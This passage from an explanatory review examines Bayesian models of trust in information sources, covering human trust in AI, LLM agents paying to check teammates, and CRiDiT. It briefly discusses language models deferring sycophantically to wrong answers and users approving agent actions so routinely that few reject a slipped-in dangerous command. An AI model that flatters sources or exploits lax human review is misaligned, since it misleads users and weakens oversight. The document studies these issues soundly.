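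Guo and colleagues tested TIP with 15 pairs of people and two drones, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, each participant worked with one drone, chosen at random, and then heard their teammate's rating of the other drone. Including this second-hand experience reduced the average error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one.

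These errors were measured on the same ratings used to fit the model, not on new ones. TIP has six adjustable parameters for each person and drone, two more than the version without second-hand experience, and only 16 ratings to fit, so some improvement was likely in any case. A later conference paper, *Enabling Team of Teams*, also reports an experiment with 15 pairs and none with a larger sample.

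Credit is harder to assign when a person and an AI system produce one answer together. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the version, the adviser corrected the mistake alone, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or worked with an assistant that flagged problems automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

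Participants who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again, but those who saw the AI catch the error did not trust the AI significantly more. A Beta model with a separate record for each source would count the catch as a success for the AI. Participants may have assumed that checking a schedule is easy for a computer, in which case one more success would change little. Each person saw only one session, so the experiment does not show whether trust in the AI would grow with repeated corrections.

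### Trust in AI that does several jobs

A chatbot may be good at one task and poor at another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how 240 participants handled this, using an AI assistant with scripted answers. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time at finding grammatical errors, 60 per cent at planning trips and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order. In each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or accept the AI's answer, and then saw the correct answer.

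Biswas and colleagues asked people for the probability that the AI would be right next time, which is much closer to the model's estimated reliability than a general trust rating is. They also worked out each person's evidence count by asking, before each task, what probability the person would give after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 60 per cent and expects to move to 70 or 45 per cent has a Beta(1.8, 1.2) distribution, with an evidence count of 3.

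Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only 52 per cent as far as the Beta model implied. Other ways of handling unusable answers gave figures between 47 and 49 per cent. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as conservatism, a long-established tendency to revise beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires.

Two other explanations are possible. People may exaggerate how much a single imagined answer would change their minds, which would make their real changes look too small. Errors in measuring each person's evidence count can also lower the figure, because they make the predicted steps partly random. Only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials passed the strictest quality checks, so such errors were probably common.

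Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, since the AI's accuracy on one task in their experiment had no bearing on its accuracy on the next. But participants did not know this, and some carry-over was reasonable if they thought that an AI system that is good at one task is often good at others. Whether three points in ten is too much depends on how strongly real AI systems' abilities are correlated across tasks.

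In a model that included both participants' beliefs about the AI and their self-confidence, a rise from 50 to 90 per cent in a participant's stated probability that the AI was right roughly doubled the odds that they would accept its answer. The same rise in self-confidence nearly halved those odds. This supports Lee and Moray's idea that people's reliance on a machine depends on how their trust in it compares with their confidence in themselves.

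Some AI systems also state how confident they are in each answer. *Learning to Trust* (2026) models how people learn to interpret these statements, giving each person a baseline level of trust and a sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to the gap between the result and what the person expected. Sensitivity can become negative if the person learns that the AI is wrong more often when it states high confidence. The experiment had four versions, which differed in how well the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, and participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones in all of them.

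The Rescorla–Wagner learning rule usually moves beliefs by a constant fraction of the gap between the expected and observed outcomes, so trust never completely settles, much as when the Beta model discounts old evidence exponentially. Short experiments with an aid of stable reliability do not distinguish the rule well from the plain Beta model, because the two differ most after a long record or a change in reliability.

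Feedback on real advice often arrives late, when a person may have forgotten the advice. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* followed 53 people over several weeks as they searched images with an AI system's help and received different kinds of delayed feedback. Its best model, a decision tree with ten inputs, explained 65 per cent of the variation in trust ratings it had not been trained on. Replacing some inputs with running totals of past outcomes raised this to 70 per cent. The Beta model also stores running totals, so the improvement suggests that people keep something like a cumulative record even when feedback is delayed. But the study did not test a Beta model, and a tree with a dozen inputs can fit many patterns that the Beta model's two counts cannot.

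## Experiments on learning whom to believe and whom to check

When participants rate how much they trust a source, each has to decide what "trust" means. Experimenters can avoid this by giving participants another report from the source and seeing whether they believe it, bet against it or pay to check it.

### People and four news stations

In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine living on a planet with two policies, blue and green. On each trial a computer chose at random which policy was better. Participants saw a news station's panel of five experts, each endorsing one policy, and then marked which policy they thought was better and how sure they were.

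Each station had one success rate for trials when blue was better and another for trials when green was better, as in the two-rate version of the Beta model. The last two columns give the probability that a listener who knows both rates should assign to blue being better.

| Station | Chance an expert endorses blue when blue is better | Chance an expert endorses green when green is better | Three of five endorse blue | Four of five endorse blue |
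|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opposite | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Blue-biased | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The biased station is the hardest to interpret. A good blue policy usually gets endorsements from four or five of the station's five experts, so three endorsements are a sign that green is better. Someone who used a single reliability θ would find the experts right 70 per cent of the time and, after three blue endorsements, would put the probability that blue is better at 0.70 instead of 0.19.

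In the first experiment, 123 US adults spent 28 trials with each station and learned after every trial which policy had been better. An ideal learner keeps a separate Beta distribution for each of the two rates. If blue was better and four experts endorsed it, she adds four to α and one to β for the first rate and leaves the second unchanged. After 28 trials she has about 70 endorsements for each rate, enough to estimate a rate of 0.75 with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Participants then saw every possible panel, from no blue endorsements to five, in six further trials without feedback.

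By then, participants on average followed the helpful station, gave little weight to the random one and reversed the endorsements of the opposite one. Reversal took time to learn, and accuracy with the opposite station began at chance but nearly matched accuracy with the helpful station by the end. After three blue endorsements from the biased station, participants' average judgment was almost undecided, about halfway between the correct answer and the single-θ answer. Participants differed, though, and most made no more allowance for bias with this station than with the others.

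In the second experiment, 111 new participants received a hint after each report instead of the truth. They saw the choices of an "Independent Council" of five more experts, and knew that each was right 75 per cent of the time. If three of the five chose blue, that alone made blue 75 per cent likely to be better. The learner must then keep both possible updates and weight them, as she does for a report that nobody has checked. The number of possible histories doubles with every trial and reaches 268 million after 28 trials, although many give the same totals. A single pair of Beta curves cannot represent the result.

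People did clearly worse with the hints. They still gave weight to the random station, only weakly reversed the opposite one and showed no reliable sign of noticing the bias. In the first half of their time with the opposite station, they did worse than chance. An ideal learner with flat priors would have done almost as well with the hints as with full feedback, so people failed to use information that the hints contained. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people matched their reliance on a chatbot to its accuracy within a few rounds when they saw the right answers, but it warns that users may rarely get such feedback.

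Schulz and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to each person, with nine adjustable parameters that included starting beliefs, forgetting, and a tendency to learn faster from evidence that a station was helpful or unhelpful. The model reproduced how strongly each person followed or reversed a station, with correlations of 0.92 under full feedback and 0.80 under noisy feedback. It was much less accurate for the allowance people made for bias, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.17. A model with nine parameters can fit many patterns, and Schulz and colleagues say they meant to show that people's learning broadly resembles Bayesian learning, without arguing for one class of model.

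In the fitted model, participants started out inclined to trust experts, expecting them to be right 60 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 68 per cent in the second. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people rely more on their priors when learning is hard. But neither group knew anything about a station before its first report, so the higher figure may partly result from fitting the model to slow learning. Schulz and colleagues also point out that people tend to side with a majority, and every report in this task came from a panel.

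Under full feedback, the ratio between the two speeds of learning averaged 1.09, not reliably different from 1. Participants therefore did not give bad reports the extra weight that failures seem to get in people's ratings of automation. Failures may affect people's attitudes more than their estimates, but the tasks differ in too many ways to tell. When asked, participants did distinguish trust from usefulness. They trusted the opposite station least, but rated its help with their decisions well above their trust in it.

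### AI agents that pay to check a teammate

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust between language models by what they would spend on checking each other. Four agents play a series of escape-room games. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes when somebody submits all four answers. For the other puzzles, an agent sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round it can do one of three things:

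- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, which checks a teammate's work;
- volunteer a full password, which frees the team if it is right and kills the volunteer if it is wrong.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random, so endless checking is also dangerous. An agent that escapes keeps its remaining coins as its score. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth, D, follows a script that determines when its answers are wrong.

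Some models check more than others regardless of what their teammates do. Chen therefore compared each model with a copy that reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. If the model with memory checked less than the copy without it, Chen counted the difference as trust.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Reduction | Checks per game, D wrong once, in game 1 |
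|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The top four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Chen describes GPT-5.4-mini's trust as weak, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the model's reduction in checking is statistically significant. The samples are small, with five series of games for each model when D was always right, ten for each pattern of failures, and at least 50 separate games for each memoryless copy. Chen treats differences between models as descriptive only.

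These totals include checks on every teammate, so they are only a rough measure of trust in D. Without memory, D received only 7 per cent of GPT-5.1's checks and 3 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so nearly all of the reduction for these two models must have come from checking the other puzzles less. An agent with a memory also learns how the game tends to go, and a team that escapes sooner has fewer rounds to check anything in. Chen replies that checking depended on D's record. This was true for most of the models, but for Sonnet an early failure by D made no difference to the total.

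After one early failure, the share of checks aimed at D rose from 7 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 3 to 28 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at D, as their memoryless copies had, so they spread their caution over the whole team.

Refusing to trust reduced survival in this game. Across the series in which D sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and 44 per cent of its agents survived, compared with 1.9 checks and 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Of the Flash agents that died, 99 per cent died because nobody volunteered. Something other than distrust might have kept Flash agents from volunteering, but their extra checking did not prevent these deaths.

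### Two failures together or apart

The Beta model assumes exchangeability, so two failures should count the same whatever their order. Chen varied the order while keeping the number of failures at two, and concluded that suspicion lasts far longer after adjacent failures than after separate ones. The table gives the share of checks made on D, averaged over the games in which D was right. The last column gives the plain Beta model's probability, starting from a flat prior, that D's next answer will be wrong, averaged over the same games.

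| Games in which D failed | Opus, share aimed at D | Sonnet, share aimed at D | Beta model, chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The Beta model ignores order, but its averages differ between the three schedules with two failures. The average for failures in games 4 and 5 includes three games before D had failed, while the average for failures in games 1 and 2 includes only games after both failures. The Beta model also ranks the four schedules in the same order as Opus. Opus gave less attention to D after the adjacent failures in games 4 and 5 than after the separate failures in games 1 and 5, so adjacency alone cannot explain its behavior. Sonnet's drop from 0.57 to 0.24 is much harder to explain by averaging. The effect appears only in where the checks went, since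 Opus and Sonnet each made about as many checks in total after failures in games 1 and 2 as after failures in games 1 and 5.

Games 9 to 11 allow a fairer test, because by then each of these schedules has produced two failures and the same number of successes. An exchangeable learner would treat the schedules alike. Opus aimed 55 per cent of its checks at D when the failures came in games 1 and 2, and 39 per cent when they came in games 4 and 5. The other two models checked D less after the earlier failures than after the later ones, at 82 and 92 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 21 and 43 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Order seems to affect all three models, but not in the same direction, and each figure comes from only ten series. Chen gives no matching figures for the separate failures, but a game-by-game chart shows the two Claude models' attention to D shrinking towards its level after a single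 failure.

Exponential decay cannot explain why adjacent failures would leave more suspicion. With r = 0.9, the chance that D will fail in game 6 is 0.39 after failures in games 1 and 2, 0.44 after failures in games 1 and 5, and 0.48 after failures in games 4 and 5. Every r between 0 and 1 gives the same order, even after later successes, because the cases differ only in how recent the failures are. Decay therefore fits GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three games but predicts the opposite of what Chen found for the Claude models.

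A hidden Markov model looks more promising, since two failures in a row suggest that D has entered a faulty state. In the earlier example, the source is right 95 per cent of the time when normal and 5 per cent when faulty. After failures in games 1 and 2, the chance of another failure in game 3 is 0.66, but three correct answers bring it down to 0.06 by game 6. After failures in games 1 and 5, the chance of failure in game 6 is 0.17. The model explains why suspicion would be sharper after adjacent failures, but not why it would last longer. If the states hardly ever change, the order of failures stops mattering. A learner who also had to work out how D changes might conclude from the adjacent failures that D has bad spells, but the correct answers that followed would suggest that the spell was over.

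Chen proposes that the agents carry trust as a compressed story. They keep a running written summary between games, and two adjacent failures are easy to summarise as "D is unreliable". That is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation. D's errors are not announced, so the agents discover one only if someone checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or if a volunteer dies and they work out why. When the failures are separated, three correct answers may have led the agents to check D less by game 5, so they could easily miss the second failure. When the failures are adjacent, the second comes in game 2, while the agents are still alert. The two schedules would then contain the same number of failures but different numbers of verified outcomes, and even a plain Beta learner would end up more suspicious after the adjacent pair. Announcing every error would separate this explanation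 from Chen's.

### How much evidence a language model thinks it has

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested the evidence count more directly. They gave nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters either a written-out record of 64 coin tosses or a sentence giving the number of heads and tails. An ideal learner would treat these as the same evidence. Li and colleagues then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's forecast moved. From a flat prior, the old tosses should have 64/82 of the weight in the new forecast and the new tosses 16/82. Multiplying the ratio of old to new weight by 16 recovers the 64 tosses behind the original belief.

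The models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they read the full record, and 9 to 151 when they read the summary. Larger models were no closer to 64. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the weight was between 58 and 67 for either form, but the answer then followed the written count even if the model had miscounted. Chen's agents rely on text they wrote themselves as their memory of D, so how firmly they hold a view of D could depend on how that text is worded.

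A language model can learn roughly how reliable a source is when it sees every outcome. In a game described in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model saw after each round whether a reporter had told the truth. The reporter was truthful 80 per cent of the time, and the model's stated estimate of this rate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. The Beta model with a flat prior would show about the same rise after 13 checks. Telling the language model that it would be judged on accuracy, without giving it any record to learn from, made its performance worse.

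### Using the record

Estimating a source's reliability helps little if a model ignores the estimate. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions after seeing two peers' answers to five earlier questions and to the current one. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers then tested the models with the roles swapped on the current question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have become much less accurate. But when peers also gave their reasoning, accuracy changed by at most 5.4 percentage points, and it rose in two of four cases.

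These models had clearly learned little from the record, but that was not necessarily a mistake, since a sound argument that the model can check may be better evidence than five past answers. It is more worrying that accuracy fell below 50 per cent in every case when both peers were wrong. The models were relying heavily on their peers without using the record to decide which one to believe. Asking an untrained model to summarise each peer's reliability before it saw the current question helped, raising one model's accuracy on programming questions from 50 to 76 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to name the most reliable peer, most did so correctly over 90 per cent of the time, so the difficulty seems to lie in applying the estimate.

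In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it, and calculated the optimal course of action exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97 per cent of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 57 to 82 per cent.

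Most of the errors were in responding to evidence, not in noticing it. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs of histories designed to test this, but both choices were optimal in only 86 per cent of the pairs. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner's success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after the success and a guaranteed one after the failure. It also bought a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where no test was worth the fee.

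Giving the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states made little difference overall. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. A perfect Bayesian estimate would therefore not have been enough for the models to make these decisions correctly. The result also makes Chen's measure harder to interpret, because a model may judge its partner's reliability correctly and still buy a check that cannot change its decision.

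### Sources with a stated reputation

Many experiments tell the model how accurate a source has been instead of having the model learn it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models questions they could answer correctly, along with a source endorsing a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer more often as the source's stated past accuracy rose. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), an audit, finds larger differences between models. Gemma deferred to a misleading source 1.3 per cent of the time when the prompt described it as 20 per cent reliable, and 58.6 per cent of the time when the prompt said 90 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B barely responded to the stated reliability.

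A model can respond to a source's stated accuracy but by the wrong amount. With four options, a source that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a random guess, and one that is never right rules out the answer it names. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave two small models hints from sources with these stated accuracies, and both still moved towards the named answer. They moved away from it when the hint stated that the answer was wrong, so they could use negative evidence when it was explicit. Schulz's participants, by contrast, learned to reverse the reports of a station that was usually wrong, at least when they had clear feedback.

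Whether a model should defer to a source depends partly on what the model already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that the more competent a model was on a question, the more reliable a source had to be to help it. Deciding whether to defer based on the source's reliability alone was not the best approach for any of the nine. Models may also give too much weight to disagreement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that advice against a model's answer moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved an ideal Bayesian's, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far.

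Real sources seldom come with a stated reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, told 13 models that one of 132 real news sites had given a particular answer to a numerical question. The amount by which the models revised their own answers was almost unrelated to the site's reliability, and the site's popularity mattered about twice as much. The size of the revisions correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings of the sites but only at 0.089 with published ratings, so the models' opinions of the sites were probably a large part of the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, models could identify the reliable peer but did not use that knowledge. The tasks explain much of the difference, since Zhou's models could read each peer's record and Ashkinaze's had to rely on what they had learned in training.

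Designers can avoid both problems by keeping the record outside the language model and controlling how much weight each adviser gets. BaRe-Mem, the reliability memory built by Feng and colleagues, does this and also estimates how well the model would do without advice. Working alone, one model answered 66.5 per cent of a set of harder questions correctly. With plain access to advisers, its accuracy fell from 69.8 to 50.6 per cent as the researchers replaced more of the advice with misleading answers. With the memory, it fell only from 76.1 to 68.6 per cent, because the system consulted the advisers less often as their advice got worse, going from 90 per cent of questions when none of their answers had been replaced to 21 per cent when all had.

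## Trials of running human-AI systems

An operator deciding what to do with the next report needs an estimate of the source's reliability, but she also has to weigh the harm an error would do against the effort of checking for one.

### When to check

Suppose a check costs c, always reveals whether the report is right, and comes in time to prevent any harm. An error that gets through costs L. If the source's estimated reliability is m, accepting a report unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − m) × L. The operator should therefore accept it unchecked when

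(1 − m) × L < c

or, equivalently, when m is above 1 − c/L. If an error costs ten times as much as a check, the threshold is 0.9. If it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 0.99, and an operator who starts from a flat prior needs 99 correct reports in a row to pass it. For the detector with eight correct alarms in ten, checking is worthwhile if an error costs more than four checks.

Most checks miss some errors, and one that catches only a fraction d of them saves (1 − m) × d × L on average. If the loss from an error equals that of making ten checks, and a check catches half of all errors, the threshold for skipping the check falls from 0.9 to 0.8 because checking is worth less, even though the source is no more reliable.

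The rule depends only on the mean, because it treats each report as if it were the last. But a check also helps the operator decide what to do with later reports, and how much it helps depends on the evidence count. Suppose a source is at Beta(1.9, 0.1), with an estimated reliability of 0.95, and the loss from accepting an error equals the effort of ten checks. Accepting the next report has an expected loss of half a check, so under the rule she accepts it. But one failure would lower the estimate to 0.63, and she would then check every later report, avoiding much larger expected losses. If she expects at least four more reports, checking this one is worthwhile. For a source at Beta(190, 10), one failure would lower the estimate only to 0.945. She would still accept later reports, so that single check would not be worth the effort.

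*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often when checks are burdensome. In its game-theoretic model, one type of user checks every time until a developer has behaved well for several rounds, then checks only at random. AI stays both safe and widely used only if the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and occasional checks remain practical for users. The result comes from mathematics and simulation, without field data.

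### Separate counts for different tasks

Suppose an AI assistant is right 98 per cent of the time on routine tasks and 70 per cent of the time on difficult ones, and 80 per cent of tasks are routine. Its overall reliability is 0.924. An operator who keeps a single record for both kinds of task, with a threshold of 0.9 for accepting answers, would eventually accept everything. The table gives the expected loss per 100 tasks, counting each check as one unit.

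| Policy | Routine tasks | Difficult tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Accept everything | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Accept routine tasks, check difficult ones | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The average is correct, but it doesn't match the assistant's accuracy on either routine or difficult tasks. It would also no longer hold if the mix of tasks changed. With equal numbers of each, the same assistant would be right 84 per cent of the time.

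Keeping a separate record for each task type takes more evidence. Starting from a flat prior, an estimate needs nine correct reports in a row to rise above 0.9, so an operator with ten task types needs at least 90 checks to get all ten estimates that high. If she divides a fixed number of checks evenly among the types, each estimate will have about three times the standard deviation of a single estimate based on all the checks.

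She can save some checks by starting each new record at the assistant's overall reliability with a low evidence count, as SABER does for each object a vehicle reports. With a mean of 0.92 and an evidence count of 5, a new record starts at Beta(4.6, 0.4), and one failure lowers the estimate to 0.77. But 0.92 is already above the threshold, so under the cost rule she would accept every report on the new task and might never find out about a failure. She therefore has to check the first few reports even though the rule doesn't require it.

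Separate records help only if the operator can tell in advance which tasks are difficult. Some evidence suggests that useful divisions exist. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) compared several versions of language models and found that tests aimed at particular areas of risk could reveal declines that overall scores did not show. They describe this work as exploratory.

### The CRiDiT trial

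Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot system that estimates a person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, and displays a warning when the two diverge. Fifteen people each completed one session of artificial tasks in hiring, corporate finance or law, with five people per scenario. The system logged 144 steps. In a typical step, a participant made a request, accepted or rejected the answer, and rated its reliability and predictability, their own confidence, and how critical the task was. An observer could secretly add instructions to participants' requests to make the chatbot make a mistake, correct one or explain itself.

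The estimate of a participant's trust comes mainly from a Beta distribution that counts accepted answers as successes and rejected ones as failures. The ratings have a weight of about 15 per cent in the final estimate.

The chatbot's trustworthiness score came from the observer's judgments rather than verified outcomes. The observer recorded good and bad events and judged how serious each was, and the software combined these judgments using Dempster–Shafer theory, which leaves some belief unassigned. Ding and colleagues chose the numbers for converting events into belief during pilot runs and did not validate them. The trial therefore tested a way of responding to gaps in trust, but could not test whether a Beta distribution estimates an AI system's reliability well.

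The trial revealed three faults in the design. The chatbot's score started at 0.925 in every session, the underlying language model's result on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Participants' starting scores, taken from a questionnaire, ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The system therefore found under-trust in all 15 sessions before the chatbot had answered anything. The message for under-trust said that the system performed well in general and that the participant could rely on it.

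CRiDiT left 0.15 of its initial belief in the chatbot unassigned. Under subjective logic's usual conversion, that is equivalent to seeing about eleven correct answers and no errors, although none of this evidence came from the tasks in the trial. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from performance on similar tasks, or withholding a verdict until there is enough evidence. The participants' starting scores were also flawed, because nobody had reversed the scale for the privacy questions, so greater concern about privacy raised a person's trust score.

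The warning thresholds did not respond to risk as intended. Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal work, which they considered the riskiest, so that it would trigger action most readily. It did so least often:

| Scenario | Gap needed to trigger action | Share of steps past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.06 | 64.0% |
| Finance | 0.07 | 82.2% |
| Hiring | 0.08 | 69.4% |

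The gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller. If all three scenarios had used the same threshold, the legal sessions would still have triggered action least often, at every threshold Ding and colleagues tried. They suggest adjusting the threshold to the usual size of the gaps or to the uncertainty of the estimates.

A more basic problem is that the gap between trust and trustworthiness doesn't measure the chance of error, which the cost rule depends on. If the participant's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness are both 0.6, the gap is zero and CRiDiT gives no warning. But the answer still has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so it needs checking whenever an error costs more than 2.5 times as much as a check. Higher stakes should raise the reliability needed to accept an answer unchecked, but in CRiDiT they only reduce the gap allowed.

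The design prescribed explanations when participants over-trusted the chatbot. Explanations that added information without changing whether an answer was correct narrowed the gap between participants' trust and the chatbot's score in one of four cases, while corrections narrowed it in all six. But corrections succeeded largely because the observer counted them as good evidence, which raised the chatbot's score. There is little sign that participants became more cautious, and their trust scores rose in three of the six cases. The observer also chose when to intervene, so the comparison cannot establish which remedy works better.

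Warnings alone had little visible effect. Participants' trust scores stayed the same at 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where only a warning appeared. The scores also did not change after 16 of 25 events that lowered the chatbot's score, and Ding and colleagues conclude that participants usually tolerated such failures. The unchanged scores are puzzling because, under their formula, every new acceptance or rejection should change the count-based part of the score at least slightly. Some steps may have added no new decision to the count.

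### What acceptance measures

The number of answers someone accepts is a poor measure of how much they trust a source. Suppose users accept a chatbot's answers without checking whenever they put its reliability above 0.9, and otherwise check first. A user who puts it at 0.91 and one who puts it at 0.99 will both accept 20 answers out of 20. Estimating their trust from these acceptances, starting from a flat prior, gives 0.95 for both. A third user, who puts the reliability at 0.89, will check every answer, but if all 20 are right, she will accept them all and have the same acceptance record.

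CRiDiT's participants read each answer before accepting or rejecting it, so their decisions reflected both their trust in the chatbot and their judgment of that answer. They said they tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but not errors in calculations or sources. They may have accepted some answers they knew were flawed.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to act but reject 39 per cent of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An estimate of their trust based on acceptance rates would therefore be 0.97 from permission requests but 0.61 from plans. Users may also approve requests out of habit. When Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6 per cent rejected it. If missing an error is ten times as bad as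 having to make a check, a review that catches so few errors is worthwhile only when the source is wrong more than 74 per cent of the time. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing such reviews with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own code.

Experienced users also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise, which seems more plausible than inferring higher trust from the approvals alone or lower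 trust from the interruptions alone. People who distrusted the product may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

### Trust in a signal that everyone sees

The cost rule assumes that an operator's decision affects only her own work. On a social media platform, one AI system may label a news story as true or false for all users, and each user's judgment then becomes evidence for the next user. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a sequence of users who each have a private impression of the story and see the AI's verdict and all earlier judgments.

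Suppose private impressions are right 70 per cent of the time and users believe that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. The AI labels a story true, but the first user's impression is that it is false. If she starts from even odds, the AI's verdict raises them to 4 to 1 in favour of "true" and her impression lowers them to about 1.7 to 1, so she answers "true". She would have said the same if her impression had been the opposite, so the next user learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice. However many users agree, their agreement adds no evidence to the AI's verdict.

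If users instead believe that the AI is less accurate than they are, the first user follows her own impression. A few impressions then enter the record before the crowd settles on an answer. The formulas derived by Lu and colleagues give the probability that the crowd settles on the truth in each case:

| Accuracy of private impressions | Accuracy of the AI | Users follow the AI | Users treat the AI as weaker than themselves |
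|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.515 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.515 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

From simulations in which private impressions are right 70 per cent of the time, Lu and colleagues conclude that over-trusting a weak AI signal does more harm than under-trusting a strong one. Over-trusting an AI that is right 55 per cent of the time lowers the crowd's accuracy by 22 percentage points, leaving it less accurate than it would be with no AI. Under-trusting an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time lowers accuracy by only 8 points. More surprisingly, when the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, users who correctly believe this make the crowd slightly less accurate than users who underrate the AI, because their trust keeps their own impressions out of the record.

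The human data come from an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people judging news stories, in which the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. In a pilot study, people's private impressions were right only about 51.5 per cent of the time. When people are that close to guessing, the ranking of the two mistakes reverses. Under-trusting a strong AI loses 28 points, while following a weak one loses none (last two rows of the table). Which mistake is worse depends on how well people would do without the AI.

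Participants in that experiment under-trusted the AI on average. An ideal Bayesian who knew the accuracies would have given one AI verdict the weight of about 18 private impressions. When people saw the verdict after forming their own impression, they gave it about half the weight of that impression (95 per cent interval 0.33 to 0.67), but about 3.5 times the weight of one earlier user's judgment. Participants differed widely, and about 20 per cent fell into a group that weighted the AI at least as heavily as themselves. Lu and colleagues estimated these weights from people's choices, but they did not observe over-trust in a weak AI harming a crowd.

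In another simulation, each user received a separate AI verdict. This raised a mixed crowd's accuracy from 85 to 99 per cent when the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. The simulated verdicts were independent, but real AI models may share many errors, which would make the gain smaller.

### When the model behind a product changes

A user builds up a record of a product's answers, but the company can change the model behind the product's name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of "deepseek-chat", a name DeepSeek has used since May 2024 for several versions of its model. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in the company's safety tests.

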